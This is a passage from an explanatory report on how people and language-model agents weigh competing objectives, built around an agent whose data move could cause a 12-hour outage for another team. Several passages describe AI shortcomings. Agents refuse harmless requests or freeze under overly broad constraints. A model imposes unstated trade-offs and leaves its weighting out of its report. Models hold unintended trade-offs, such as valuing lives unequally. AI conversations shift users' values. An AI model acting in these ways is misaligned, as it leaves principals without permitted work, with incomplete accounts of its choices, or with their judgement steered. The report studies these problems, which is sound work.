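They also found that the most important objective gets less weight in long lists. Its average weight was 0.4 in hierarchies with up to five objectives but 0.18 in those with more than 15, where 71% of the objectives had a weight of 0.05 or less. In three of the larger applications, the five to eight least important objectives together had as much weight as the most important one.

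Environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for economic ones, and the environment ranked first in 77% of the sets of weights. Social objectives also had more weight than economic ones, by 0.29 to 0.21. This may be partly because many participants represented groups concerned about the environment and few would have had to pay for the project. The options may also have differed little in cost in some applications. Neglect of ranges probably contributed too. In a study of wind farms, one participant gave seven times as much weight to a one-point gain in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, as to a difference of €117 million in investment.

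Marttunen and colleagues did not find the bias toward equal weights that earlier research, mostly on how people divide up money or probabilities, had suggested. Across 96 sets of weights on the main objectives, the highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15, and in only 5% of the sets was the lowest more than 80% of the highest. Even when the main headings were the familiar economic, social and environmental objectives, only 5 of 55 sets came close to equal.

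This result rules out a general habit of giving equal weights, but not a milder pull toward equality. A person whose true weights were 0.6 and 0.1 might report 0.43 and 0.15, and the test would not detect the shift. The asymmetry bias may be a sign of this pull, because it involves giving branches similar weights regardless of what they contain.

The sample has other limits. The researchers chose applications to cover hierarchies of many sizes rather than drawing them at random. Fourteen came from Finland and Switzerland and were already familiar to the team. Each application supplied between one and 25 sets of weights, and some sets were group averages, which hide differences between individuals. The researchers couldn't use many published applications because they didn't report their weights properly.

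Marttunen and colleagues recommend trying to simplify any hierarchy with more than 15 objectives, avoiding deep hierarchies, and directly comparing objectives from different branches. An agent can easily make these comparisons by listing all the final weights together and asking the company whether it really cares more about the first objective than the second.

### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

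Some errors come from the method and would occur even if people answered every question perfectly. The best-known example concerns the analytic hierarchy process, which 20 of the 61 applications used. In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that adding a copy of one option could reverse its ranking of two others.

It can happen with just two of the options for the records. Suppose the company says that A is three times as good as C on time, C is four times as good as A on outage, and the two objectives matter equally. The traditional version of the method converts each comparison into scores that add up to 1:

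| Option | Time | Outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.525 |

C wins. Then the agent notices that it could carry out the same plan from a different server, with exactly the same results, and adds this to the list as another option. The scores in each column must still add up to 1, so they all shrink:

| Option | Time | Outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
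| A | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.356 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |
| Copy of C | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |

A now wins because the agent found a second way to spare the other team, and that team is offline for 12 hours as a result. Two options share most of the points for outage, so C's advantage over A on outage has fallen from 0.6 to 0.333, while A's advantage on time has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4.

The additive value model with fixed ranges doesn't have this problem, because adding a copy of C doesn't change the best and worst levels. Giving the best option on each objective a score of 1 would also prevent the reversal here, since A would score 0.625 and C 0.667 with or without the copy.

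Defenders of the method have replied that rank reversal can be an advantage. People's preferences do sometimes change when copies appear. For example, someone might like a hat less after seeing a shelf of identical ones. But Hayashi (1999) points out in *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies* that there was no evidence that the calculated reversals matched the reversals in people's actual preferences. The defence also doesn't fit the records case, where sparing the other team is worth just as much if there are two ways to do it. Agents should be especially wary of rank reversal because they can generate near-identical plans with almost no effort.

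Hayashi lists other criticisms of the method. One is that a scale ending at 9 can force people to contradict themselves. If time is five times as important as cost, and cost is five times as important as electricity use, then time should be 25 times as important as electricity use, but the scale doesn't go that high. Another is that people compare importance without reference to ranges, which makes range insensitivity likely. Lin had people compare the options before the objectives, but the resulting weights were still less sensitive to ranges than swing weights.

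### Weights in the wrong method

Rank reversal is one example of the more general mistake of changing the scale of the scores without adjusting the weights. Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009), in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, warn that this can change the final ranking in any weighted average. Option D reversed the order of A and B in this way, although it was a bad plan and not a copy.

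Analysts also reuse weights from one method in another, where the weights mean something different. In the additive value model, weights are rates of exchange, so saving enough money can make up for a longer outage. In outranking methods such as ELECTRE, weights work more like votes. Suppose three objectives have 45%, 20% and 35% of the votes, and one option beats another on the first two. That option has 65% of the votes, which is enough if the rule requires a simple majority but not if it requires 85%. The size of its lead on each objective usually can't make up for the missing votes.

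*Proper and improper uses of MCDA methods in energy systems analysis* (Cinelli, Burgherr and colleagues, 2022) looked for mismatches like these in 56 published case studies. The researchers described each study by 156 features, such as the type of data and the kind of answer the decision maker wanted, then used their own software to compare each description with 205 methods. In 33 of the studies, or close to 60%, the analysts had not used the most adequate method for their problem.

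The most common mistake, made in 14 studies, was to use weights from the analytic hierarchy process, or a closely related method, in a different type of method. Two other studies put vote-like weights into an additive value model. Some analysts treated rankings as measurements or ignored obvious interactions between objectives.

The 60% figure should be read with some caution. Cinelli and colleagues used their own software to judge the studies, and had to infer or assume about 11% of the information they entered. They also counted some fairly mild faults, such as one study's calculation of scores when a simple ranking could have been enough. An inadequate method can still recommend the best option, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% of the studies gave bad advice. But specialists made these mistakes in published analyses. An agent that assembles a method from memory could easily make them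 too, and its principal would be less likely to notice.

### What software can fix

An agent can prevent many of these errors without knowing anything about its principal's preferences. It can rescale a weight whenever its objective's range changes. When it divides an objective into parts, it can split the original weight among them until the principal says otherwise. It can merge duplicate options, record the question that produced each weight, and refuse to use it in a formula that needs a different kind of weight. A short program would do this bookkeeping more reliably than a person or a language model, which may have biases of its own.

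Software can't supply a preference that the principal doesn't have. The company may never have thought about how much it would pay to spare another team an hour of outage. When the agent asks, the company has to work out an answer on the spot, and the starting number or the wording may influence that answer. Starting once from a low number and once from a high one, then averaging the two answers, gives a more stable result, but it may not be more accurate because the company might not have had a definite view before it was asked.

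The gap between two answers is still useful. Suppose the company's answers imply 50 points for cost when the agent works up from the bottom and 70 when it works down from the top. The choice switches from B to C at about 67 points, so the first answer favors B and the second favors C. Averaging them to 60 would favor B and hide the disagreement.

The agent would do better to ask about the point where the choice changes. Sixty-seven points for cost means that the company values an hour of work at $40, so the agent can ask, "Would you pay more than $40 to finish an hour sooner?" The company may find this much easier to answer than a question that uses the 100-point scale. The $40 figure could also act as an anchor, but the company only has to say whether it would pay more than that. If the company still doesn't know, the agent has learned that the preference isn't settled, and further questions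 about weights are unlikely to help.

### Whether weighting improves decisions

None of these experiments followed real decisions to find out whether people who used MCDA ended up better off. That would be difficult, because a good decision can turn out badly and people disagree about what counts as a good result. Weights can't be checked against the truth either. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that when two methods give different weights, we can't tell which better reflects what a person wants.

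People's satisfaction doesn't help much in choosing between weighting methods. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked participants how well each method's scores reflected their own opinions, from 1 (very well) to 5 (very badly). The averages were all between 2.4 and 2.8, so people were about equally happy with the methods, even though the methods often recommended different jobs.

Sun provides some of the better evidence for MCDA, although it concerns a known bias rather than results. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, even when something better is available. Sun showed different groups the same options but varied which one, if any, was presented as the status quo. People who ranked the options without help moved the status quo and similar options up. After everyone had worked through value scores and weights, the groups' rankings were much more alike. The bias still affected the weights,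 but it no longer changed the ranking of the main options.

This matters to an agent in the middle of a task because whatever it is already doing is the status quo. The agent with the records was carrying out A when it found the other team. If it asks the company whether to continue, the company may say yes just because A is already under way. The agent can instead ask the company to compare saving 30 hours with sparing a team 12 hours of outage, without mentioning which plan is under way.

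## Whether language models weigh objectives better than people

If the company is unavailable, the agent with the records could choose the weights itself. A language model can keep comparing objectives without fatigue, and researchers have started having models perform the whole of MCDA. Recent models are very good at applying a rule they are given, but there is much less evidence that the weights they supply are stable or that a principal would agree with those weights.

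### Models that run the whole method

Most of this work uses the analytic hierarchy process. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses ChatGPT 5 to simulate a panel of experts that weights ten criteria, because consulting real experts takes too much time and effort.

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models carry out every step. A model receives a question, the possible answers and a few solved examples. It proposes criteria, compares them in pairs, turns the comparisons into weights, scores each answer and explains its choice. The test was 60 legal questions, such as what type of trademark "Salt" would be for packages of sodium chloride (a generic one). This is how often each model chose the correct answer:

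| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Whole process in one prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three prompts in turn | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Several agents with fixed roles | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Several agents set up by a coordinator | not tested | not tested | 65.0% | 81.7% |

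Only GPT-4o-mini improved, and its best result was about five more correct answers out of 60. All four models are old and small, so current ones might gain more. But a trademark's type doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so accuracy on such questions shows whether the process helps a model apply the law. It is almost no evidence of whether the weights it assigns to competing goals balance them well.

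A second test came closer to a real trade-off. Two of the models tried to restore the published order of the top ten universities in each of two rankings. The process brought the order closer to the published one in two of the four comparisons and further from it in the other two. Even a perfect match would only have reproduced the publisher's weights, which may not suit a student who cares mainly about fees.

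The study also shows how hard the method is for people. Pairs of law students, trained by an expert, produced 20 sets of criteria and comparisons, and Han and colleagues had to discard 12 as invalid or inconsistent. They give no such figure for the models, so we can't tell whether the students or the models were more consistent.

### Tidy matrices

A set of comparisons is inconsistent if, for example, time is twice as important as cost, cost is twice as important as the outage, and yet time and the outage are equally important. The consistency ratio measures how inconsistent a set is. Zero means perfectly consistent, and analysts usually accept anything below 0.1. Models often miss this standard without help. *CritLens* (2026) reports that only 57.3% of the comparison tables its model generated met it.

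Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2AHP*, built a system that makes the tables consistent. It takes a goal, a list of options and about 20 expert documents. A program groups paragraphs with similar meanings into a tree, and a model names each group as a criterion and drops those that don't fit the branch above. Several model "experts" then compare the criteria separately, and the program averages their answers. Another model, the leader, can add limits, such as that safety must count at least three times as much as cost. Within those limits, the program finds the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

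Σ (ln aᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ))²

Here aᵢⱼ is the experts' average estimate of how many times more important criterion i is than criterion j. Finally, a model scores each option on each criterion, and the system outputs a ranking that a reader can trace back to the documents.

All of the system's tables passed the consistency test, even when it ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but this was almost guaranteed because the system starts from a list of weights. Any such list implies consistent ratios, so the table will be consistent whatever the weights are. A rival system in which models debate the weights never passed on Llama 3.1 8B, though it always passed on GPT-5.2.

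Suppose a model rates time as three times as important as cost and nine times as important as the outage, and cost as three times as important as the outage. The consistency ratio is zero, and the weights are 0.692 for time, 0.231 for cost and 0.077 for the outage. A wins, and the other team loses 12 hours. If another model gives the same ratings with time and the outage swapped, its consistency ratio is also zero, but C wins.

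Wu and colleagues also tested the rankings themselves by comparing the system's order for 20 candidates with quality levels they treated as correct, in six scenarios about films, hotels and beers. On a measure where 1 is a perfect top five, the system beat both rivals in five scenarios, usually by a small margin. For family hotels it scored 0.974, against 0.950 for the better rival. In a separate test of its parts, the same system scored 0.993 for family hotels, and removing the consistency step lowered that score by only 0.016. The full system's two scores differ by more than this, at 0.019, so the benefit of the consistency step is uncertain.

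This is a better test than tidiness because it measures whether the weights put good options first. It still assumes that one order is right for everyone, though a family that would give up the pool for a cheaper room might rank the options differently. The leader's limits may be the most useful part of the design for an agent, since a developer could set them using trade-offs the principal has stated.

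### Whether models have trade-offs to measure

A model's answers would be worth collecting only if there were something stable behind them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model to choose between pairs. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula predicted the choices as well as possible:

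P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two outcomes with the same average utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

If a model's choices are coherent, they imply rates at which it would trade one outcome for another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this. Nobody had instructed the model to value lives this way. A model can therefore have fairly orderly trade-offs that its developer would reject.

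The method averages out the common fault of choosing an option for its position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. That is sensible for estimating an underlying preference. But an agent in the middle of a task usually sees its options in only one order, so such a model would pick whichever came first.

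Forcing a choice can also create a preference where there is none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were one of these two. "Depends" may be the best answer to such an abstract question, and a decision analyst would then ask what it depends on.

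When the researchers dropped these neutral answers, the remaining ranking often better predicted a model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. So some models have a few firm priorities, and much of the rest of the ranking comes from how the question is asked.

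A later replication found the same coherence but questioned whether it shows that the models are motivated by their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If the utilities motivated the models, they should have produced better work for outcomes they ranked highly than for those they ranked low.

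Offering the models a better prize didn't noticeably improve their work. Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the work with the better prize 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. This experiment measured effort, and a model's preferences might still affect which of two options it recommends. But a developer can't assume that the weights a model gives in a questionnaire are the ones that guide its work.

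### What changes a model's weights

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, checked objective weights from small Qwen3.5 models before using them to plan hospital services. Models playing a patient, a doctor and an operations manager chose between pairs of emergency department plans that differed in waiting time and in how many hours a minor injuries unit was open. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Only two of the six combinations of model and role showed evidence that the plans' results helped to predict the choice once the order was known.

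Direct ratings worked better. Models in different roles rated waiting, idle time and overtime differently, and their ratings changed with conditions in the clinic. When the models discussed their ratings, the differences between roles could disappear or even reverse, but a simple average of the ratings preserved them. An agent that consults several copies of itself should therefore average their first answers before they discuss them.

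Wording also affects how models weigh objectives. People tend to care less about price and more about quality when they buy for pleasure than when they buy for practical use. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording. Every model sensibly preferred low prices and high quality, but how much more it would pay for higher quality changed unpredictably. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models that rated outcomes one at a time gave more weight to gains than to equal losses, while people in the same kind of experiment gave more weight to losses.

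Using only one prompt can create an apparent difference between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a comparison by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. The question in the original prompt was "Should I pull the lever?", and "Yes" was always listed before "No". With different wording, GPT-4o also chose to save the larger number 99% to 100% of the time.

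### Missing tests of ranges and splitting

These studies don't test for the two best-documented human errors, which are ignoring how widely an attribute varies across the options and giving an objective more weight when it is split in two. A search found no such tests on current models. The hospital study doesn't test for the first error because it varied patients' current waiting time rather than how much the available plans could change it.

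Models may make the second error. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimated what models would pay for hotel features, suggests that features with longer descriptions may get more weight. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found that some models decide by counting criteria. They gave six open-weight models, with no step-by-step reasoning, a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The instructions said to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on something, and banned majority voting. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer was better on more criteria. A model that decides this way would count an objective twice if it were split into two criteria.

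An experiment could settle the matter using cases like the records. To test whether a model adjusts its weights to the range of outcomes, researchers would ask it for weights when the longest outage is 12 hours, and again after adding an option with a 48-hour outage. They would tell it that every hour does equal damage. If the model gave outage and time equal weight in the first version, it should give outage four times the weight of time in the second. A model that only doubled the relative weight would have made a third of the required change, about as much as people made in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiment.

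To test splitting, researchers would describe the outage on one line in half the prompts and on two lines in the other half, as six hours in the morning and six in the afternoon. The total weight should stay the same across the two versions. The researchers should keep both descriptions the same length and randomize the order and labels of the objectives. They would need dozens of cases, repeated runs, and a group of people answering the same questions.

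Researchers should infer the weights a model gives to objectives from its choices, as well as asking for them. A model trained on text about biases in weighing objectives may report textbook weights but still show those biases in its choices.

A model might pass without using the principal's weights, so a further test would vary the principal. Researchers could describe one company whose past decisions imply a rating of 20 for the outage, which makes A the best option, and another whose decisions imply 200, which makes C the best. They would then check whether the model chooses A for the first company and C for the second.

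### Following a rule and filling a gap

Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminates the counting error when the rule is explicit. Three models that Pan and colleagues tested with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1 Sol never broke it in 400 conflicts, where it first had to read the actual answers and judge them on each criterion. People applying a rule thousands of times are unlikely to match that accuracy.

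When the prompt left the trade-off open, however, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 176 of the same 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. It had usually identified correctly which answer was better on each criterion, but it supplied a trade-off that no one had given it. An agent told to move records "quickly and cheaply" is in the same position once it discovers the outage. Its report could describe all three options accurately without stating the weighting it used to choose among them.

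The developer's rules often leave conflicts among objectives unresolved. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) built scenarios in which principles conflict, using 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Different models often resolved the same conflict differently, and the scenarios with the most disagreement tended to expose problems in OpenAI's Model Spec.

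When developers don't specify how a model should weigh its objectives, training determines the weights, sometimes in ways the developers didn't intend. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to various qualities when they judge answers. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduced a way to break a training reward into weighted objectives in plain language. In one case, this method revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts.

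### Whose weights they are

A principal could try to replace these weights with a list of priorities in the prompt. Mahajan and colleagues tried something similar, giving each model its own ranking of 16 values before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. A principal's list might work better, especially if it has only three items, but having a program do the weighting is safer. In *JudgeProfile*, telling Qwen3.5 4B which six qualities mattered raised its accuracy as a judge from 63.8% to 66.8%. Having a program reweight the model's separate judgments of those qualities raised it to 68.6%.

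The program needs a source for its weights. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) has a model score the options, then calculates each criterion's weight from how well it separates the options. Like other weights calculated from data, these don't measure what the principal cares about.

Even the right weights may give the wrong answer if someone else supplies the scores. Pan and colleagues used comparisons in which four people had judged pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. A program picked a winner only when one answer was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one, so it needed no weights. It contradicted a person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three people.

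A model can also miss a conflict because of how it scores the answers. In 23 pairs, all four people agreed that each answer was better on at least one of the three qualities. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol still declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid runs on these pairs. It followed the rule correctly each time, because its own scores showed no conflict. Similarly, an agent could decide that a 12-hour outage is harmless and see no reason to ask the company about it.

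Asking the person a few questions helps, up to a point. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 people to narrow down that person's weights, though no weights fitted the choices of two people. Narrowing the weights allowed the program to settle 110 more comparisons. In the 106 where the person had a clear preference, it was wrong 16 times (15%), which is too often for a serious outage.

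### Asking the principal to confirm

The obvious safeguard is for the agent to discuss the conflict with its principal and ask them to confirm the weights. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about how the agent does this. In the preregistered study, 200 American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

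For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help people think and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation shifted toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale (about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from rating values such as achievement and power higher, while ratings for concern for others barely fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

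The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues measured general values, not which action people recommended, so we don't know whether a conversation would change the price a company puts on an hour of outage. But the records case involves the same kind of conflict, between the company's own interests and another team's. If a manager agrees to a weight after ten minutes of discussion, the agreement may partly reflect what the agent emphasized. The manager may not notice this influence, since how favorably people in the study rated the model didn't predict how much their values shifted.

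The agent should therefore first ask the manager for the trade-off, in a short fixed message that gives the hours, the dollars and the people affected. It shouldn't suggest a weight, because that could anchor the manager's answer. It can discuss the trade-off afterward and record any change in the answer. If the manager has learned a new fact, such as that the other team has a deadline tomorrow, the later answer is better. If no fact has changed, the agent should treat the two answers as a range.

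Asking again the next day would let the effect of the conversation fade, but the delay is worthwhile only if a modest change in a rating could change the decision. In the records case, a modest change to the cost rating could make C the best option, while B would remain the best option even after a large change to the outage rating.

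## Duties, limits and new options

So far, the agent has assumed that it may cut the other team off for any length of time if doing so saves enough hours and dollars. Suppose it then learns that the law forbids cutting that team off for more than 4 hours. Option A, with its 12-hour outage, would be illegal no matter how much it saved.

### When savings buy a breach

Under the additive value model, the agent still rejects A, but only because of the prices. If A's fast transfer service were free, A would beat B by about $67, and the agent would choose A and break the law. The model assumes that a large enough saving can always make up for a longer outage.

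Raising the weight on the outage keeps bigger savings from outweighing it, but also makes the agent too careful about lawful outages. If the weight is above 150 points, C scores higher than B, and the company spends 15 more hours to avoid a 2-hour outage that the law allows. With straight-line values, the fifth hour of outage lowers the score as much as the third, although only the fifth is illegal.

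The same problem appears in experiments with simulated robots. *LexiSafe* (2026) trained a controller on reward minus weighted penalties for speeding and crashing. When the weight on crashing was small, the controller often broke the crash limit to earn more reward, and none of the weights tested gave satisfactory results. In a toy example from *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a path had three goals in order of priority: avoid walls, avoid a lawn, and be short. Only five of 20 weight settings avoided every collision. The best of these gave walls a weight of 30 and the lawn 3. Raising only the lawn's weight, to 10, put the path more than a centimetre into a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

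The best weights did about as well as a method that imposed the priorities directly, so well-tuned weights can keep an agent within a limit. But adding a new objective mid-task changes the balance among the weights, and there may be no time to retune them.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single weighted score is valid only if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. They also prove that some mistakes do not come from choosing the wrong weights. Suppose the agent moves the same records in two countries, and only one of them limits outages. Options A and B each take the same time, cost the same and cause the same outages in both countries, so any weighted sum of those figures ranks them the same way in both. If A is the right choice where there is no limit but breaks the limit in the other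 country, the sum must be wrong in one of them, so the agent has to know which rules apply before it calculates a score.

### Limits that leave nothing

The simplest remedy is to treat the legal limit as a constraint. The agent rules out every option that breaks the limit, then weighs the rest. This eliminates A, however cheap it becomes, and B still beats C. The agent still gives the outage the same weight when comparing the remaining options, because the company may prefer no outage to a lawful one of 2 hours.

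This fails when no option meets every constraint. Suppose the move also has to finish within 20 hours because the company's contract for the old system is about to end. A breaks the outage limit, B and C miss the deadline, and the agent can't determine from the constraints which one to relax. In such cases, Zhou and colleagues would have the agent ask, refuse or pass the decision to someone else. They also warn that overly broad constraints make an agent refuse harmless requests.

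An agent that keeps discovering constraints will reach this point often. If each of 20 independent constraints rules out a tenth of the possible options, only about 12% survive. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe a similar problem, which they call "decision paralysis", in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. It affects agents that judge each action by its worst score on any objective. With enough objectives, every action scores badly on something, so the agent does nothing.

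They suggest that the agent ask a human when the cautious rule blocks an action that a simple sum would have selected and no other usable plan remains. The agent can't safely do nothing while it waits, though, because leaving a move half-finished may keep the other team offline for more than 4 hours.

### Strict priority

Another approach is to rank the objectives and consider a lower one only when the options tie on every higher one. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes it for AI systems, with rules such as "comply with shutdown" at the top and users' instructions below the developer's moral principles.

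Strict priority always leaves the agent an option, because it picks the best of those available. But even a tiny difference on the first objective outweighs any difference on the others. Suppose avoiding the outage comes first, and the agent finds a way to cut B's outage to one minute. The agent must still choose C, because C causes no outage. By the company's own ratings, B would be worth about $400 more than C on time and cost, while avoiding the minute of outage would be worth about $2.

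One repair is to allow some slack. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) mentions earlier work in which an agent pursues lower-priority objectives while tolerating a specified loss on higher-priority ones. If the agent may accept up to 2 hours more outage than the best option causes, B remains eligible and wins on time. If it may accept only 1 hour more, C wins. The company therefore has to choose the amount of slack, and that choice sets a trade-off between the objectives.

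Smith and colleagues try to do without a fixed threshold, partly because it may be impossible to set one in advance. One of their formulas turns a score x on each objective into

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

and then adds up the results. Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. A loss of 1 unit takes a gain of about 4.6 units to offset, but a loss of 3 units takes a gain of about 190 million. Small breaches are therefore open to trade, and large ones are practically forbidden.

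However, the result depends on the units. A loss of 3 hours becomes 180 when measured in minutes, which no realistic gain could offset. Smith and colleagues tested this formula on four small grid worlds. It worked well when they rescaled the reward for doing the task, but less well when they rescaled the penalty for side effects.

### Veto thresholds

An outranking method such as ELECTRE, which treats weights as votes, could still favor A. If time had 60% of the votes and the rule required a 60% majority, A would outrank both B and C. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) describes the same weakness in country rankings, where a country that does very badly on one indicator can win most comparisons.

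A veto threshold prevents this by setting how large a gap on one objective must be before the worse option can't outrank the better one, however many votes it has. With a threshold of 4 hours on the outage, A can't outrank B or C, because its outage is 10 hours longer than B's and 12 hours longer than C's. But the threshold measures only the difference between options, so it doesn't enforce a legal limit. If the only options had outages of 9 and 12 hours, the 3-hour gap wouldn't trigger a veto, even though both options were illegal.

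ELECTRE TRI, a version that sorts options into categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", solves this by comparing each option with a fixed standard. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, explains how the veto takes effect gradually. Suppose the standard is 25 hours of work, a cost of $1,000 and no outage, and the votes are 0.4 for time, 0.2 for cost and 0.4 for the outage. An option that meets the standard on time and cost has support of s = 0.6. The objection to its outage, d, rises from 0 at 1 hour to 1 at 4 hours. If d is greater than s, the option's credibility falls to

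s × (1 − d) / (1 − s)

B has a 2-hour outage, so d is 0.33 and its credibility stays at 0.6. If the outage were 3.5 hours, d would be 0.83 and credibility would drop to 0.25. At 4 hours, credibility would be zero.

Even with three objectives and two categories, someone has to supply 16 of these numbers for ELECTRE TRI. Ersek Uyanık warns that people asked directly for such values may give arbitrary ones, and knows of no rigorous way to obtain all of them by direct questioning. But *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018) reports that the veto thresholds in one application "were easily assessed". In the records case, the law supplies the most important threshold.

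When no law sets a limit, Ersek Uyanık recommends asking people to judge concrete options, and finds the limit by repeatedly halving the range. The agent could ask, "Would you accept a move that cuts the other team off for 6 hours?" and then try 3 or 9 hours, depending on the answer. Four answers narrow a 12-hour range to 45 minutes. If the company replies that it depends on how much the move saves, the agent has found a trade-off and should weigh the savings against the time the other team is cut off.

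### Conflicts that nobody planned for

Designers can settle some conflicts between rules in advance, for example by letting a self-driving car enter a bike lane to avoid a crash. But *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that listing every such conflict is often intractable, so planning systems usually deal with conflicts as they arise. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, ask what an agent would need to know to do this well. They use "constraint" to cover laws, orders, social norms and goals.

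They start by classifying the conflicts. The examples from the records case are new.

| Main type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | Two rules directly contradict each other | One rule says to delete the old records now, another to keep them for seven years |
| Unsatisfiability | Two rules rest on values with no common unit | Saving money and keeping a promise |
| Mutual exclusivity | Two actions need the same time or space | The agent can't copy records and restore the other team's access in the same hour |
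| Mutual exclusivity | Meeting one rule makes another impossible to meet | Shutting the old system down on schedule destroys data the other team needs |
| Uncertainty | The agent lacks a fact | It doesn't know when the other team needs the system |
| Uncertainty | Chance affects the result | The copying may fail and prolong the outage |

Designers can often remove contradictions between rules before an agent starts work. Jones and colleagues therefore concentrate on the other two types, which depend on the situation the agent ends up in. They propose a process with five steps, which draw on seven kinds of knowledge:

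1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before following an existing policy.
2. Work out its type and structure, such as whether two different duties collide or two instances of the same duty.
3. Look for information that might matter. The agent needs an up-to-date picture of the situation and a sense of which sources to trust. It must also know what its tools can do outside their usual role, and be able to treat a duty as a cost or a cost as a duty.
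4. Propose courses of action, judge whether each would actually settle the conflict, and choose one. The agent's preferences must be detailed enough to reflect what people care about.
5. Carry out the choice and check that the conflict is over.

Decision analysis contributes mainly to the fourth step. Jones and colleagues reviewed ten earlier approaches and found that none fully covered all seven kinds of knowledge.

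### A ship, a sailor and some pirates

An autonomous naval ship illustrates the process. In the first case, the ship has an urgent order to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard and is between 5 and 15 miles behind. The ship has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port, so it has only about an even chance of saving the sailor.

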